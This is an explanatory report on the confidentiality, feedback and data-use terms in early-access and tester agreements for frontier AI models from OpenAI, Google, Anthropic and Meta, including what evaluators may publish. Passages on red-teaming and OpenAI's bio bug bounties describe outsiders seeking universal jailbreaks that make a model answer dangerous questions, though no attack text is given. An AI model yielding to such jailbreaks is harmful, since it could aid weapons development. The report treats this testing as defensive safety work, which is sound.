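# Nondisclosure, feedback and data-use terms in early-access agreements for frontier AI models

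## Who gets a model before release, and what the contract has to settle

An early-access agreement for a frontier AI model is a contract that lets people outside the developer use the model before general release. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The outsiders often receive a snapshot, a saved version of the model that may differ from the one the public gets later. Most early-access agreements are secret, and many come with a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids the recipient from revealing information defined as confidential. The terms determine, for instance, whether an organization that finds a dangerous capability may tell anyone, and whether the developer may improve its products using a company's prompts.

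### The recipients

Commercial partners are mostly companies that build products on another company's model. They want to know before launch whether the new model will work in those products. The developer wants trials on real business tasks and customers who can vouch for the model. *We got early access to GPT-5.1 Thinking. Naturally, we tested it* (Ostwald, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service, quietly ran OpenAI's model through its own benchmarks for tool calling and instruction following. *OpenAI and Deutsche Telekom launch collaboration to deliver powerful new AI products* (Fulde) announced that the German telephone company would get an "alpha-phase model" as part of a multi-year collaboration.

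Developers also invite individuals, such as the artists who tried OpenAI's video generator Sora in 2024. They want to use a new tool early, and the developer wants to learn of uses and complaints its own staff would not have thought of, and sometimes wants publicity. Researchers can also take part as individuals. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) governed a program in which safety researchers applied to use forthcoming models, including the reasoning model o3-mini.

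Red-teamers try to provoke harmful or faulty behavior in a model so that the developer can correct it before the public encounters it. They want paid work and a part in making the model safer. OpenAI pays members of its *Red Teaming Network* for their time, and they work under an NDA on projects that may stay confidential indefinitely.

Third-party evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, are outside organizations that test a model or review a developer's safety claims. They want to reach and publish their own judgment, while the developer wants outside support for its claims and a check on its blind spots. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which uses the word "assessor", describes independent testing, reviews of the company's methods, and probing by subject-matter experts. The kind of work affects what the contract must protect. Before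 releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it for harmful uses to estimate the worst that others could do with it. Outside reviewers got records of the test runs and details of the retraining, so an NDA for that kind of review mainly protects documents.

Government testing bodies want to know what a model could do for an attacker or a weapons program. The developer gets expertise it cannot easily hire and, presumably, some goodwill from a government that may regulate it. The main American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have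 had agreements since 2024. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said that those partnerships now "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). The National Security Agency has since taken a key role in the government's voluntary testing program, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

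### How the documents stack

A tester usually agrees to several sets of terms. The first is typically the developer's general agreement for business or cloud customers, which covers payment, liability and acceptable use. The developer then adds service terms for beta products, terms for the particular test program, and often a separate NDA.

OpenAI could fit its Early Access Terms into four bullet points because they add to its *Business Terms*, which already incorporate the company's service terms, its publication and usage policies and any order form. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, class early access as a "Beta Service". OpenAI offers such services "as-is" and without indemnity, so it does not promise to cover the customer's costs if a third party sues. Paid contractors are also subject to OpenAI's *Professional services security measures*, which form part of its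 supplier agreements and apply to every system on which a supplier handles confidential data. OpenAI's contracts with evaluators also use the word "Supplier", so evaluators may well fall under the same rules.

When contract documents conflict, the more specific one usually prevails. OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement ranks the order form first, then the service-specific terms, the agreement itself, and the company's policies. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* likewise override its commercial terms. Google's Pre-General Availability Program Agreement, last changed in January 2023, is the clearest public example of a full hierarchy. It covers cloud products in general and overrides the customer's cloud agreement, but any special terms for a particular test override it.

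A customer who reads only the base agreement can misunderstand which terms apply. Google's program agreement lets the company use any data a customer puts through a test product to develop and improve that product, and the agreement prevails even over the customer's data processing addendum. Anthropic's service terms similarly override zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer does not store prompts and outputs after processing them. For any model Anthropic designates a "Covered Model", it may retain and review that material even if the customer has such an arrangement. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid customers to show a preview model's outputs to third parties, but exempt a list of models, including Gemini 3 Pro, when customers use them on Google's enterprise agent platform.

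OpenAI's Early Access Terms are "additional terms" and do not specify which terms control in a conflict. American courts generally give specific terms more weight than general ones, and negotiated terms more weight than standard ones, so the Early Access Terms would probably prevail. It is less clear whether an earlier, separate NDA would still apply, because OpenAI's Services Agreement supersedes all earlier agreements on its subject matter, which includes confidentiality. Anyone who wants an earlier NDA to survive would be wise to write that into the order form.

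### The questions every contract answers

The contract must settle what the tester may say. It can restrict discussion of the test results, the model's outputs, or the mere fact of access. Even for ordinary business customers, OpenAI's Services Agreement bars both sides from making public statements about the relationship without written permission. An early-access contract must also settle who owns the results, what the developer may do with the tester's comments and prompts, and how much it may monitor the tester's use of the model. In its early-access program for researchers, OpenAI may review prompts and the model's answers to enforce its terms, but it has given some evaluators zero data retention "where needed".

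Google may suspend a tester at any time and must explain why only if doing so is reasonably practicable. OpenAI may withdraw early access without notice. Google's cloud testers agree that they have no expectation of compensation. OpenAI offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, though some decline it. It says that payment never depends on the findings.

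Much of this depends on which of three kinds of material is involved. Feedback is what a tester chooses to tell the developer, such as comments, suggestions and bug reports. Usage data consists of the prompts a tester enters and the outputs the model returns, and it accumulates even if the tester never writes to the developer. Work product is what a contracted tester produces for the job, such as results, transcripts and reports. The labels vary between contracts. Usage data is "Customer Content" in OpenAI's Services Agreement and "Customer Test Data" in Google's program agreement. It is "Opt-in Data" in Google's terms for trusted testers of Gemini for Google Cloud, who are people invited to use an unreleased product under special terms.

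Developers usually take the widest rights over feedback. OpenAI's Services Agreement allows the company to exploit feedback "without restriction or compensation", but not to use customers' prompts and outputs to improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. Work product raises a different problem, because the developer may have paid for a report that the evaluator wants to publish.

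### Why the secrecy clauses exist

Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), information is a trade secret only if the owner "has taken reasonable measures to keep such information secret" and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, treats actual secrecy, reasonable measures and value as separate elements. A developer that showed an unreleased model to fifty companies without asking them to promise confidentiality would struggle to prove actual secrecy and reasonable measures.

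The NDA also makes it easier to sue a tester who discloses a trade secret. Disclosing a trade secret without consent is misappropriation if the person knew that it came with a duty of secrecy. A signed NDA creates that duty and is good evidence that the tester knew of it.

The U.S. Code expressly excludes reverse engineering from the "improper means" of learning a trade secret, so a tester who worked out from a model's answers how the developer had built it might not break trade-secret law. Developers therefore forbid it by contract. OpenAI's early-access terms prohibit attempts to extract its technology, and also distillation, which means training another model to imitate the first one's outputs.

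Trade-secret law explains only part of the secrecy. OpenAI's Services Agreement defines confidential information to include any business, technical or financial information that the recipient should reasonably understand to be confidential, whether or not it is valuable. Such a clause could cover an embarrassing fault that is not a trade secret. Developers also worry that rivals could learn from a leak what a model can do and when it will launch.

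The risk of misuse is another reason for confidentiality, and a serious one in safety testing. OpenAI has given cybersecurity and biosafety evaluators versions of its models without the usual safeguards, and NIST reports that developers frequently do the same for CAISI. Someone could do real harm with a stolen login to such a model or a published transcript of its best answers. This is a strong reason to tightly control access and hazardous details, but a much weaker reason to withhold whether the model passed.

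### A worked example

Suppose a developer lets Lindmoor Desk, an invented company that answers customer mail for hotels, test a model snapshot for three weeks. In the second week, an employee pastes in a guest's email about a booking on "3/5", meaning 3 May, and asks for a reply, but the model confirms the booking for 5 March. In a bug report to the developer, the employee describes the error, suggests that the model ask when a date is ambiguous, and quotes the guest's full email, including their name.

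| Material | What it is | Who has to keep it confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the error and the suggested fix | Feedback | Lindmoor, because it reveals how an unreleased model behaves |
| The prompt and the model's reply, as logged by the developer | Usage data | The developer, as its customer's content; Lindmoor too, if the contract covers outputs |
| The guest's email, as quoted in the bug report | Feedback that repeats usage data | The developer; Lindmoor may also owe secrecy to the hotel and the guest |
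| The snapshot's name and the fact of the test | The developer's own information | Lindmoor |

If OpenAI's Services Agreement applied, the email in the prompt would be confidential, and OpenAI could not use it to improve its services without consent. But OpenAI could use feedback without restriction, and the feedback quotes the same email. The agreement does not settle which rule governs. Google addresses this overlap more directly, at least for customers who join its user-research program. If they choose to include personal data in their feedback, Google may use it along with the rest, subject to confidentiality, and will not publicly display feedback that identifies an end user without written consent. However, the hotel guest is probably not an end user, having never used the product.

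Lindmoor could have avoided the problem by reproducing the error with a made-up email. Google warns its Gemini testers not to process personal data or sensitive confidential information with the test services. The example involves no work product, since nobody hired Lindmoor to test anything. If the developer had paid Lindmoor for a written assessment of how the model handles dates, that assessment would be work product, and the two companies would have needed to agree on who could publish it.

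### The evidence and its weaknesses

Since outsiders can rarely read a signed contract, they have to work from partial evidence:

- Published terms give exact wording, but a large partner may have negotiated something different.
- Contract excerpts released by a developer are real clauses, though the developer picked them; OpenAI calls its own "illustrative".
- Partner announcements establish that access took place. They are marketing, and contain few terms.
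- Testers' accounts come from a handful of people, some with a grievance, while those who honor a strict NDA stay silent.
- Evaluators' disclosures come from organizations that want access again next time, and often the developer has reviewed them first.
- Press reports can rest on sources and documents that no reader is able to check.
- Academic proposals concern the contracts their authors would like to see, and are weak evidence of those in force.

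Official announcements of government testing are reliable about who signed but give few details of the terms. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November.

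## Google's and Meta's published tester terms

Google publishes several sets of tester terms, written at different times and not always consistent. The most relevant set governs the Gemini for Google Cloud Trusted Tester Program, in which business customers try unreleased versions of Google's AI assistants for writing code and running cloud systems. These terms, last modified on March 27, 2024, fit on a page and deal almost entirely with data.

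### The Gemini terms, clause by clause

A customer that opts in gives Google a worldwide, royalty-free license to use, copy and modify its "Opt-in Data". Opt-in Data includes the customer's prompts and outputs, but only those within a Google Cloud project that uses one of the test products. Customers divide their Google Cloud work into projects, so a company can keep its other data outside the license by running the test in a separate project.

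The license covers three purposes:

1. making sure that results fit their context and are of high quality;
2. diagnosing problems and checking how well the model performs;
3. improving and developing the test products and any Google Cloud Platform service, with data that Google has aggregated, de-identified or pseudonymized.

Google must disguise the data before using it for product development. It may use raw prompts, including any names or code they contain, to check quality and diagnose faults. The terms do not mention training a model, but "improve and develop" would normally include it. The license is limited "solely" to the listed purposes, so Google could not, for example, use the prompts to target advertising.

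The customer also "instructs" Google to use the data in these ways. Under European data-protection law, a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf needs the customer's instructions, so this wording helps Google justify uses beyond running the service.

Google owns any improvements that result from its use of the de-identified data. The customer keeps its existing rights in its prompts, because the license is non-exclusive and does not transfer them. But if Google builds a feature from a database repair method it finds in a tester's prompts, Google owns the feature and owes the tester nothing.

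The warning against entering personal, regulated or sensitive confidential data is in capital letters. The customer also promises that it has every consent Google needs to use the data. A programmer who pastes in a client's source code without permission may therefore put their employer in breach of its contracts with both Google and the client. The warning is awkward for a coding assistant because the tool is of little use without access to the code, which many companies consider sensitive.

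A customer may opt out of providing more data. Google will then "initiate deletion" of the Opt-in Data, but it may keep and use any de-identified data perpetually. The terms set no deadline for completing the deletion and do not define "de-identified". The missing definition matters most for pseudonymized data, in which names are replaced with codes that someone with the key can reverse. The product-development clause lists pseudonymized and de-identified data separately, which suggests that Google must delete pseudonymized data. But the next sentence refers to "the de-identified data", apparently meaning everything on the list, in which case Google may keep both.

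### Whether newer terms have replaced them

Google was still publishing the March 2024 version of its tester terms in September 2026. On the day it last modified them, Google also renamed Duet AI for Google Cloud as Gemini for Google Cloud, according to its log of changes to its cloud terms, so the modification may have done little more than update the name.

Google has since revised its general terms for pre-release cloud products (in December 2025 and May 2026) and its preview terms for generative AI (several times from September 2025 onward). The tester terms override conflicting agreements only on their own subject matter, which is mainly Opt-in Data, so the newer documents control most other questions.

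Google's product documentation protects customers more than the contract does. According to *Configure prompt and response sharing for Gemini Cloud Assist*, as it stood in July 2025, Google cannot log or examine a customer's prompts unless the customer turns sharing on. If the customer does, Google stores anonymized prompts and responses for at most 180 days and never uses them to train or fine-tune a language model. But the same page lists the trusted-tester terms as part of the contract that governs the data, and those terms include neither the 180-day limit nor the ban on training. To enforce the 180-day limit, a customer would have to argue that the documentation narrows the license.

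Google may give office workers who try new Gemini features stronger data protection than it gives programmers in its trusted-tester program. Businesses can try unreleased Gemini features in Docs, Gmail and other Workspace products through a program that changed its name in July 2026 but kept its terms, according to Google's *Gemini Alpha is now Gemini Beta* (2026). Only an administrator can turn these features on. Google applies its ordinary data processing addendum to them and expressly excludes Section 6.1(b) of its Workspace pre-release terms, which apparently allows Google to use customers' test data, including personal data, to develop and improve pre-release products.

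Individuals who join Workspace Experiments with personal accounts have less protection. Google may keep copies of their data for up to four years if human reviewers have seen them.

### What remains after 10,000 prompts

Suppose Lindmoor Desk, the invented company that answers hotels' mail, opts in to the Gemini program. Its programmers submit 10,000 prompts and receive 10,000 outputs before the company opts out on day 60. By then Google has de-identified 6,000 of the exchanges.

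| Material | Position after the opt-out |
|---|---|
| The 10,000 prompts and 10,000 outputs in their original form | Google must start deleting them, with no deadline for finishing |
| De-identified copies of 6,000 exchanges | Google may keep and use them forever |
| Any pseudonymized copies | Unclear, because the terms do not define "de-identified" |
| Features that Google built with the de-identified data | Google owns them |
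| Comments that the programmers emailed to Google | Outside the opt-out, because they are feedback and not Opt-in Data |

Google might be able to keep more than the 6,000, because no clause forbids it from de-identifying the other 4,000 exchanges before it finishes deleting the originals. A judge might think this defeats the purpose of opting out, but Lindmoor would have to go to court to find out. If the 180-day limit in the Cloud Assist documentation applied, even the anonymized copies of the last prompts would be deleted by about day 240.

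Lindmoor should also ask for deletion explicitly. Under the Gemini terms, Google starts deleting data when it receives the opt-out, but the opt-out form for its *Trusted Tester Program* only stops further use of the data. A customer that wants the data deleted must email its Google contact separately.

The Gemini terms do not specify whether Lindmoor could keep using the test products after opting out. In at least one other preview, Google told invited customers that they would lose the feature if they opted out. That preview was for Grounding with Google Search, which lets a model draw on search results.

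Google's older Pre-General Availability Program Agreement is worse for a tester who wants to leave, because Google deletes test data only when the customer's whole cloud agreement ends. Google's right to use the data also survives the end of the test. If Lindmoor tested a product on those terms and remained a Google Cloud customer for ten years, Google could hold the test data, including any personal data, for that whole time.

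### Secrecy and publication

The Gemini tester terms have no confidentiality clause of their own. They rely on the customer's main cloud agreement and on the Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products. Those additional terms have banned showing outputs to third parties since at least their April 2024 version. The current terms also limit customers to evaluation and testing unless Google permits other uses in writing.

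Google exempted 12 models from these restrictions in April 2026 and now exempts 17. The exemptions help people who use announced previews. Google is unlikely to put an unannounced model on a public list, so someone testing one would need written permission to show its outputs to anyone outside the company.

The ban covers outputs but not opinions, so it would not stop a tester from writing that a model was bad at Python. That statement might still break the confidentiality clause in the Pre-General Availability Program Agreement, which protects anything that is marked confidential or that people would normally consider confidential in the circumstances. The agreement has no separate rule on public statements, but an unannounced product's name, features and faults would probably all be confidential.

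The agreement also binds Google by treating the customer's test data and feedback as confidential information. Google may use them to improve its products but may not freely pass them on. The agreement makes confidentiality subject to the U.S. Freedom of Information Act and similar laws, so a reporter might be able to obtain a state agency's test records unless an exemption applied.

The terms for Co-Scientist, a Google system of AI agents that proposes scientific hypotheses and experiments, briefly included something close to an approval right, meaning a developer's right to refuse publication of a tester's report. Under the April 2026 version, customers needed Google's written agreement, which could be an email, before publishing work based on their use of Co-Scientist. The clause covered any work that drew on the system, so a biologist who used it to plan an experiment would have needed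 Google's agreement to publish the results. Customers also had to cite Google's original paper on the system. Google has since dropped both requirements, perhaps because the first was such a demanding condition for scientists.

### Benchmarks

Google's general cloud terms let customers run benchmark tests, but customers must run the tests themselves. They may publish the results if they also publish everything others would need to replicate the tests, and if they let Google benchmark their public products and publish those results. A customer acting on behalf of a large cloud provider needs Google's written consent even to run the tests.

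An earlier version was stricter. *DeWitt Clause*, a post on Google's developer forum, quotes a rule that required customers to get Google's written consent before publishing any benchmark of its Spanner database. Such rules are called DeWitt clauses after David DeWitt, a database researcher whose published tests displeased Oracle.

The current benchmark rule covers "Services", which technically exclude pre-release products. But Google applies the terms for Services to those products, with some changes, so a tester can make a reasonable case that the benchmark right extends to previews. The ban on disclosing outputs would still apply. A tester could perhaps publish a score of 71%, along with the prompts and settings, but not the model's answers. Readers could not check the grading or, until the model's release, rerun the test. For an unannounced model, the confidentiality clause would probably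 bar publishing even the score.

### Feedback, and Meta's contrasting rule

Google does not require feedback in any of these agreements. Its master cloud agreement, in a copy published by the government reseller Carahsoft, lets customers offer suggestions "at [their] option" and lets Google use them without restriction. The special terms for one Workspace test also require the customer's administrators to agree to let Google contact them for feedback, though they need not supply any.

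The Google Workspace Trusted Tester Agreement, an undated contract for people who try unreleased office products, has much harsher terms for feedback once a tester has given it. Google owns everything a tester chooses to submit, except software the tester has written. If the law prevents a full transfer, the tester must grant an exclusive license or whatever other reasonable rights Google requests. The feedback is also confidential, so a tester who sends Google a list of faults may be unable to publish that list unless the faults are already public.

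Meta's early-access terms for its AI glasses, last modified on September 30, 2025, require participants to give feedback as a condition of access (Meta, 2025). The terms provide for surveys, interviews and focus groups. OpenAI, by comparison, leaves feedback optional. Meta's terms cover a device program rather than the testing of an unreleased frontier model, so they are useful here only as a contrast.

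Participants also assign all rights in their feedback to Meta, without payment or credit. Meta defines feedback to include problems, ideas and "results", and forbids participants from disclosing any of it to third parties. Its definition of confidential information covers the participant's own use of the product and their relationship with Meta. A participant who told a friend "I'm testing Meta's new glasses" could be in breach, unless Meta had already made that public. Participants need Meta's written approval for any public announcement about the product, and Meta may refuse for any reason.

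There is a case for requiring feedback, since a company testing unfinished glasses learns less from people who never report a fault, and participants can leave at any time through the device settings. But Meta also collects logs and diagnostic data, so it would learn something even from participants who report nothing. The same terms would be far more damaging in a contract with a third-party evaluator, because the developer would own the results and the evaluator could not publish them or even disclose that it had done the work.

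### How access ends

The contracts make it easy for either side to leave, but many of the tester's obligations continue afterward.

| Terms | How access can end | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Google's general terms for pre-release cloud products | Either side gives written notice at any time; Google may suspend or discontinue the product without notice | Not specified in the pre-release clause |
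| Google's Pre-General Availability Program Agreement | Either side gives written notice, with immediate effect | Confidentiality and Google's rights over test data and feedback |
| Google's Workspace Trusted Tester Agreement | Either side gives written notice, with immediate effect | Confidentiality and Google's ownership of submissions |
| Meta's terms for AI glasses | Either side terminates immediately for cause, or on 30 days' notice without cause | Confidentiality and Meta's ownership of feedback |

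Meta's 30-day period gives participants little protection, because another clause lets Meta end access at any time without notice. Both of Google's tester agreements require a departing tester to return or destroy Google's confidential information if Google asks. The Workspace agreement extends this requirement to the tester's own submissions, so a tester could lose the notes that would support a later complaint.

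Google and Meta both limit how much a tester can recover for a loss. For pre-release cloud products, Google limits its liability to $25,000 or the limit in the customer's main agreement, whichever is lower. In the Workspace agreement, its limit is $100 or the monetary value of the tester's feedback, whichever is less. Since Google pays nothing for feedback, it could try to argue that this limit is zero. Meta's limit is $100.

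### Private versions and enforcement

At least some testers have signed terms that differ from those on the public Gemini page. Google's opt-out form cites Sections 3(b)(iii) and 3(c)(ii) of the tester terms, but the public terms have no numbered sections. The form also allows for "the applicable equivalent section in your TTP terms", so Google evidently expected the wording to vary between customers.

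The published documents leave plenty of room for private exceptions. Google can permit commercial use or disclosure of outputs in an order form, and a test application can override the Pre-General Availability Program Agreement. A bank or telephone company that spends heavily on Google's cloud could have negotiated a firm deletion deadline, a ban on keeping de-identified data, or permission to publish its results. It could also have accepted stricter secrecy in return for earlier access. The standard terms are therefore decent evidence of what Google offers customers with no bargaining power, but not of what its largest partners sign.

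Published terms also do not show whether a company enforced them. A company that reserves the right to suspend testers at any time may never do so, or it may suspend everyone who posts a screenshot. Google's public terms do not show whether it has ever expelled a tester for disclosing an output, how long it takes to delete a customer's prompts, or whether it refused any scientist permission to publish while the Co-Scientist clause was in force.

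## OpenAI's and Anthropic's published terms for pre-release access

Google wrote its tester terms mainly for business customers, while OpenAI has published terms for people testing whether a model is dangerous. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety and security researchers to apply for access to its next models. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* suggested that they build new evaluations or controlled demonstrations of how a reasoning model could do serious harm without safeguards. Applications closed on January 10, 2025. The program did not replace OpenAI's formal testing, and the evaluators who test early checkpoints in depth negotiate their own contracts.

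### The Early Access Terms

OpenAI let participants use the models for safety research only and forbade them to share their access. A researcher with a start-up could not test the model in the start-up's product. A professor could not pass a login to a doctoral student, although the student could probably have had a separate account if the university had signed the contract.

OpenAI's Early Access Terms forbid using outputs to train any model, which is stricter than the Business Terms, OpenAI's general agreement at the time. The Business Terms barred customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI's, but allowed them to train a classifier, a model that sorts data into categories, as long as they did not distribute or sell it. Under the Early Access Terms, a researcher who collected o3-mini's harmful answers could not use them to train a filter that catches such answers,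 which is fairly standard safety research.

OpenAI's right to review prompts and completions (the model's answers) is for enforcing the terms, not for studying the model or learning from the researchers. The company can withdraw access without a reason.

Feedback is optional, but OpenAI may use it without restriction, so researchers have particular reason to be careful with it. Suppose a university lab emails OpenAI 40 test questions that the model failed. OpenAI may then train on them, and if it does, a later model's score on those questions will be poor evidence of how safe that model is. The questions are better protected if the lab only enters them as prompts, because the Business Terms barred OpenAI from using customers' prompts and outputs to develop or improve its services.

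OpenAI's Early Access Terms contain no publication clause. They do not require participants to submit a draft, wait for the model's launch or keep their results secret, but they are only part of the contract.

### What the terms inherit

OpenAI's underlying Business Terms were dated November 14, 2023, and its Services Agreement replaced them on May 31, 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a post on its developer forum. People who tested o3-mini before its launch therefore worked under the Business Terms, while participants in a similar program today would presumably work under the Services Agreement.

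OpenAI has revised the Services Agreement since May 2025. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, last captured it in October 2026, and that version is dated January 1, 2026. The clauses on confidentiality, feedback and publicity have probably changed little, because the version of OpenAI's agreement that the U.S. government's purchasing agency approved on April 30, 2026 has nearly the same wording.

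Both contracts let the recipient of confidential information use it only to exercise rights and fulfill obligations under the agreement. The recipient may share it only with employees, contractors, agents and others who need to know it and have agreed to equally strict confidentiality terms. A co-author at another university probably does not qualify. Neither side has to protect information that becomes public through no fault of its own, or that it develops without using the other side's confidential information.

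The Business Terms barred OpenAI from using customers' data to improve its services, with no exception for customers who agreed to it. The Services Agreement allows this use with the customer's consent, so OpenAI could now make that consent a condition of early access. The government version more specifically bars OpenAI from training any models on the data, or otherwise using it "for commercial advantage", unless the customer explicitly agrees.

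Under the Business Terms, OpenAI could suspend a customer if the law required it, to prevent a security risk or other credible harm, or for repeated or material violations of its policies. The Services Agreement keeps similar grounds but also commits OpenAI to reasonable efforts to give notice, to limit the scope of any suspension over a security emergency, and to restore access once the customer fixes the problem. Early-access participants lose most of this protection because OpenAI may cut them off without notice. Under terms the U.S. government negotiated, OpenAI may suspend a federal agency only when the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency, not merely for breaking the agreement.

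The beta services section of OpenAI's Service Terms, which covers early access, has no rule on secrecy, feedback or publication. It mostly removes protections. OpenAI does not promise that a beta tester's content will be secure, or that the content will not be lost or damaged. The Services Agreement adds that beta services have not gone through the same security measures and auditing as finished products, and that OpenAI accepts no liability for them. If the lab's 400 unpublished questions leaked, the lab would have little chance of recovering anything from OpenAI.

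The Services Agreement also poses a problem for safety research because it forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", which is what red-teamers try to do. OpenAI classes prompts and outputs that break this rule as "Abusive Customer Content" and may keep them after the contract ends, although it would normally delete a customer's content within 30 days. The Early Access Terms have no exemption for red-teaming, so a new program under the Services Agreement would need to add one.

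### Whether a tester may publish

Neither business contract gives OpenAI the right to approve a tester's report, but publishing the report before the model's launch could still breach confidentiality.

A tester's case for publishing is strongest for outputs. Both contracts assign all of OpenAI's rights in outputs to the customer, and people can normally publish what they own. The contracts also class outputs as confidential information, without specifying whose. The natural reading is that outputs are the customer's confidential information, which OpenAI must protect, because the clause groups them with the customer's prompts. OpenAI could reply that an output from an unreleased model also reveals OpenAI's confidential information about how that model behaves.

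Scores are harder to classify. The confidentiality clause covers information that one side disclosed to the other, and the lab itself discovered that OpenAI's model failed 40 of the lab's 400 questions. However, it needed confidential access to do so, and the exception for independent development does not cover work that relied on the other side's secrets. Both sides therefore have a decent argument, and a cautious lab would ask for written permission. After launch the problem mostly disappears because anyone can run the same questions, though a score for a snapshot that OpenAI never released might remain confidential.

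Because the Services Agreement bans public statements about the relationship, a lab could publish a paper on a released model's failures but would need OpenAI's written permission to add that OpenAI had given it early access. Readers need that fact to judge whether the lab had a conflict of interest.

Both contracts also incorporate OpenAI's Sharing and Publication Policy, which is the obvious place to look for permission. Under the Services Agreement, company policies rank last when documents conflict, so OpenAI could argue that the confidentiality clause overrides any permission the policy gives. The lab could answer that there is no conflict, because OpenAI allows disclosures that the agreement "expressly" permits and the policy is part of the agreement.

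In practice, OpenAI seems to have expected researchers to publish papers. It wrote in its invitation to them that it hoped their work would contribute to safety research more broadly. At least one academic team posted results on o3-mini two days before January 31, the date on the model's system card, which is the official report on its safety testing (OpenAI, 2025). It is unclear whether the team asked OpenAI first, and OpenAI could have required a separate NDA from other participants.

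The duty of confidentiality might end with the contract under the May 2025 Services Agreement, which omits it from the list of sections that survive termination. The Business Terms and the government version of the agreement both include it. The omission looks like a drafting mistake, and an arbitrator might well decide that a customer must keep protecting secrets it has already received.

A tester who misjudges what they may disclose could owe large damages. OpenAI's Services Agreement normally limits damages to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, which could be nothing for free access. But the limit does not apply to willful misconduct, and deliberate publication might qualify. The agreement also entitles OpenAI to seek "equitable relief", such as a court order to stop the disclosure.

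### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic leaves more of its terms to documents that only participants see. It offers optional programs that give selected customers models or capabilities that others cannot use, and it presents any additional terms before customers join. Those terms also determine how much notice, if any, participants get before losing access.

Anthropic's general contract is its *Commercial Terms of Service*, and the company was still using the June 17, 2025 version when ConductAtlas captured it in October 2026. The service-specific terms add that Anthropic provides anything in pre-release, beta or preview form "as-is" and temporarily. They limit the company's liability to the lesser of $1,000 and the customer's fees over the previous twelve months, so a tester who paid Anthropic nothing in that period could recover nothing.

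Feedback is voluntary. Anthropic may use it "at its own risk and without obligation to Customer", so it owes the tester no payment. The phrase about risk slightly favors the tester, because Anthropic would have trouble blaming them if their suggestion turned out to infringe another company's patent.

Anthropic's terms prohibit it from training models on customers' prompts and outputs, and the beta clause makes no exception for unreleased models. Customers can opt in by joining the Development Partner Program, which lets Anthropic use their submitted data for its products, including to train models. Terms for a particular early-access program could presumably require the same consent.

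Anthropic's terms, like OpenAI's, have no clause on publishing test results. Their confidentiality clause is about as broad as OpenAI's and would normally cover an unannounced model. They are clearer than OpenAI's on outputs, which they expressly make the customer's confidential information, and this strengthens a tester's case for publishing them. But Anthropic may require the customer to destroy Anthropic's own confidential material, such as notes on an unreleased model, and the duty of confidentiality expressly continues after the contract ends.

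Anthropic's publicity rules are almost the reverse of OpenAI's. Anthropic may publicly name a customer unless the customer opts out, and the customer must "consider in good faith" any request for an executive's quote or joint marketing. The terms do not forbid customers from saying they use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, but the confidentiality clause would still bar a company testing an unannounced version from disclosing it.

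The commercial terms also do not restrict benchmarks or set conditions for publishing the results, as Google's do. The closest restriction is that Anthropic forbids customers to use its services to build a competing product or service, to train competing models, or to reverse engineer the services. A hotel company comparing three models before choosing one is clearly safe, but a rival developer that used Claude's results to decide what to fix in its own model would risk breaking this rule, because it could be using the service to build a competitor.

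This clause could be awkward for early commercial testers, who often sell AI products themselves. Anthropic expressly lets customers build products on its models, but it also sells a coding tool. A company that tests an unreleased Claude model for its own coding assistant might be doing something the contract both permits and forbids. Getting Anthropic's written approval would be sensible.

### Secrecy after release: the biology bug bounties

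OpenAI also uses NDAs for tests of models that the public can already use. Its biology bug bounties reward outsiders for finding a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets a model to answer a whole set of dangerous questions it should refuse. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened applications to test ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) scheduled testing to start on September 16. OpenAI had deployed both models before announcing the bounties.

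Both programs offered $25,000 for the first true universal jailbreak to clear all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to clear them with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the challenge to five questions and did not offer the $10,000 prize. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private program, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

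The published rules for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 apply the NDA to "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". The July 2026 announcement also requires an NDA but does not list what the NDA covers.

OpenAI has a good reason to keep the prompts secret. Anyone can use a released model, so publishing a universal jailbreak for it before OpenAI fixes the flaw could help someone make a weapon. The answers might be dangerous too. Secrecy about findings is harder to justify, because a participant could report that the safeguards had failed without revealing how. The rule on communications would presumably stop a participant from disclosing that OpenAI had rejected a valid report or taken months to act on one.

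The published rules include no end date for the secrecy. Security researchers often agree on a deadline after which they may describe a flaw, and a similar deadline here could let participants describe their findings while keeping the prompt secret. The NDA also binds participants who win nothing. Someone who found the same jailbreak with an ordinary ChatGPT account would not be under this NDA, although looking for it might break OpenAI's usage rules.

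### Logging, reading and ending access

People often use "monitoring" for three separate powers: recording what a tester does, reviewing it, and ending the tester's access. A developer can use any of them without the others. It can store logs that nobody opens, have software scan prompts as they arrive and keep nothing, or cut off a tester whose prompts no one has read, perhaps because the test period is over.

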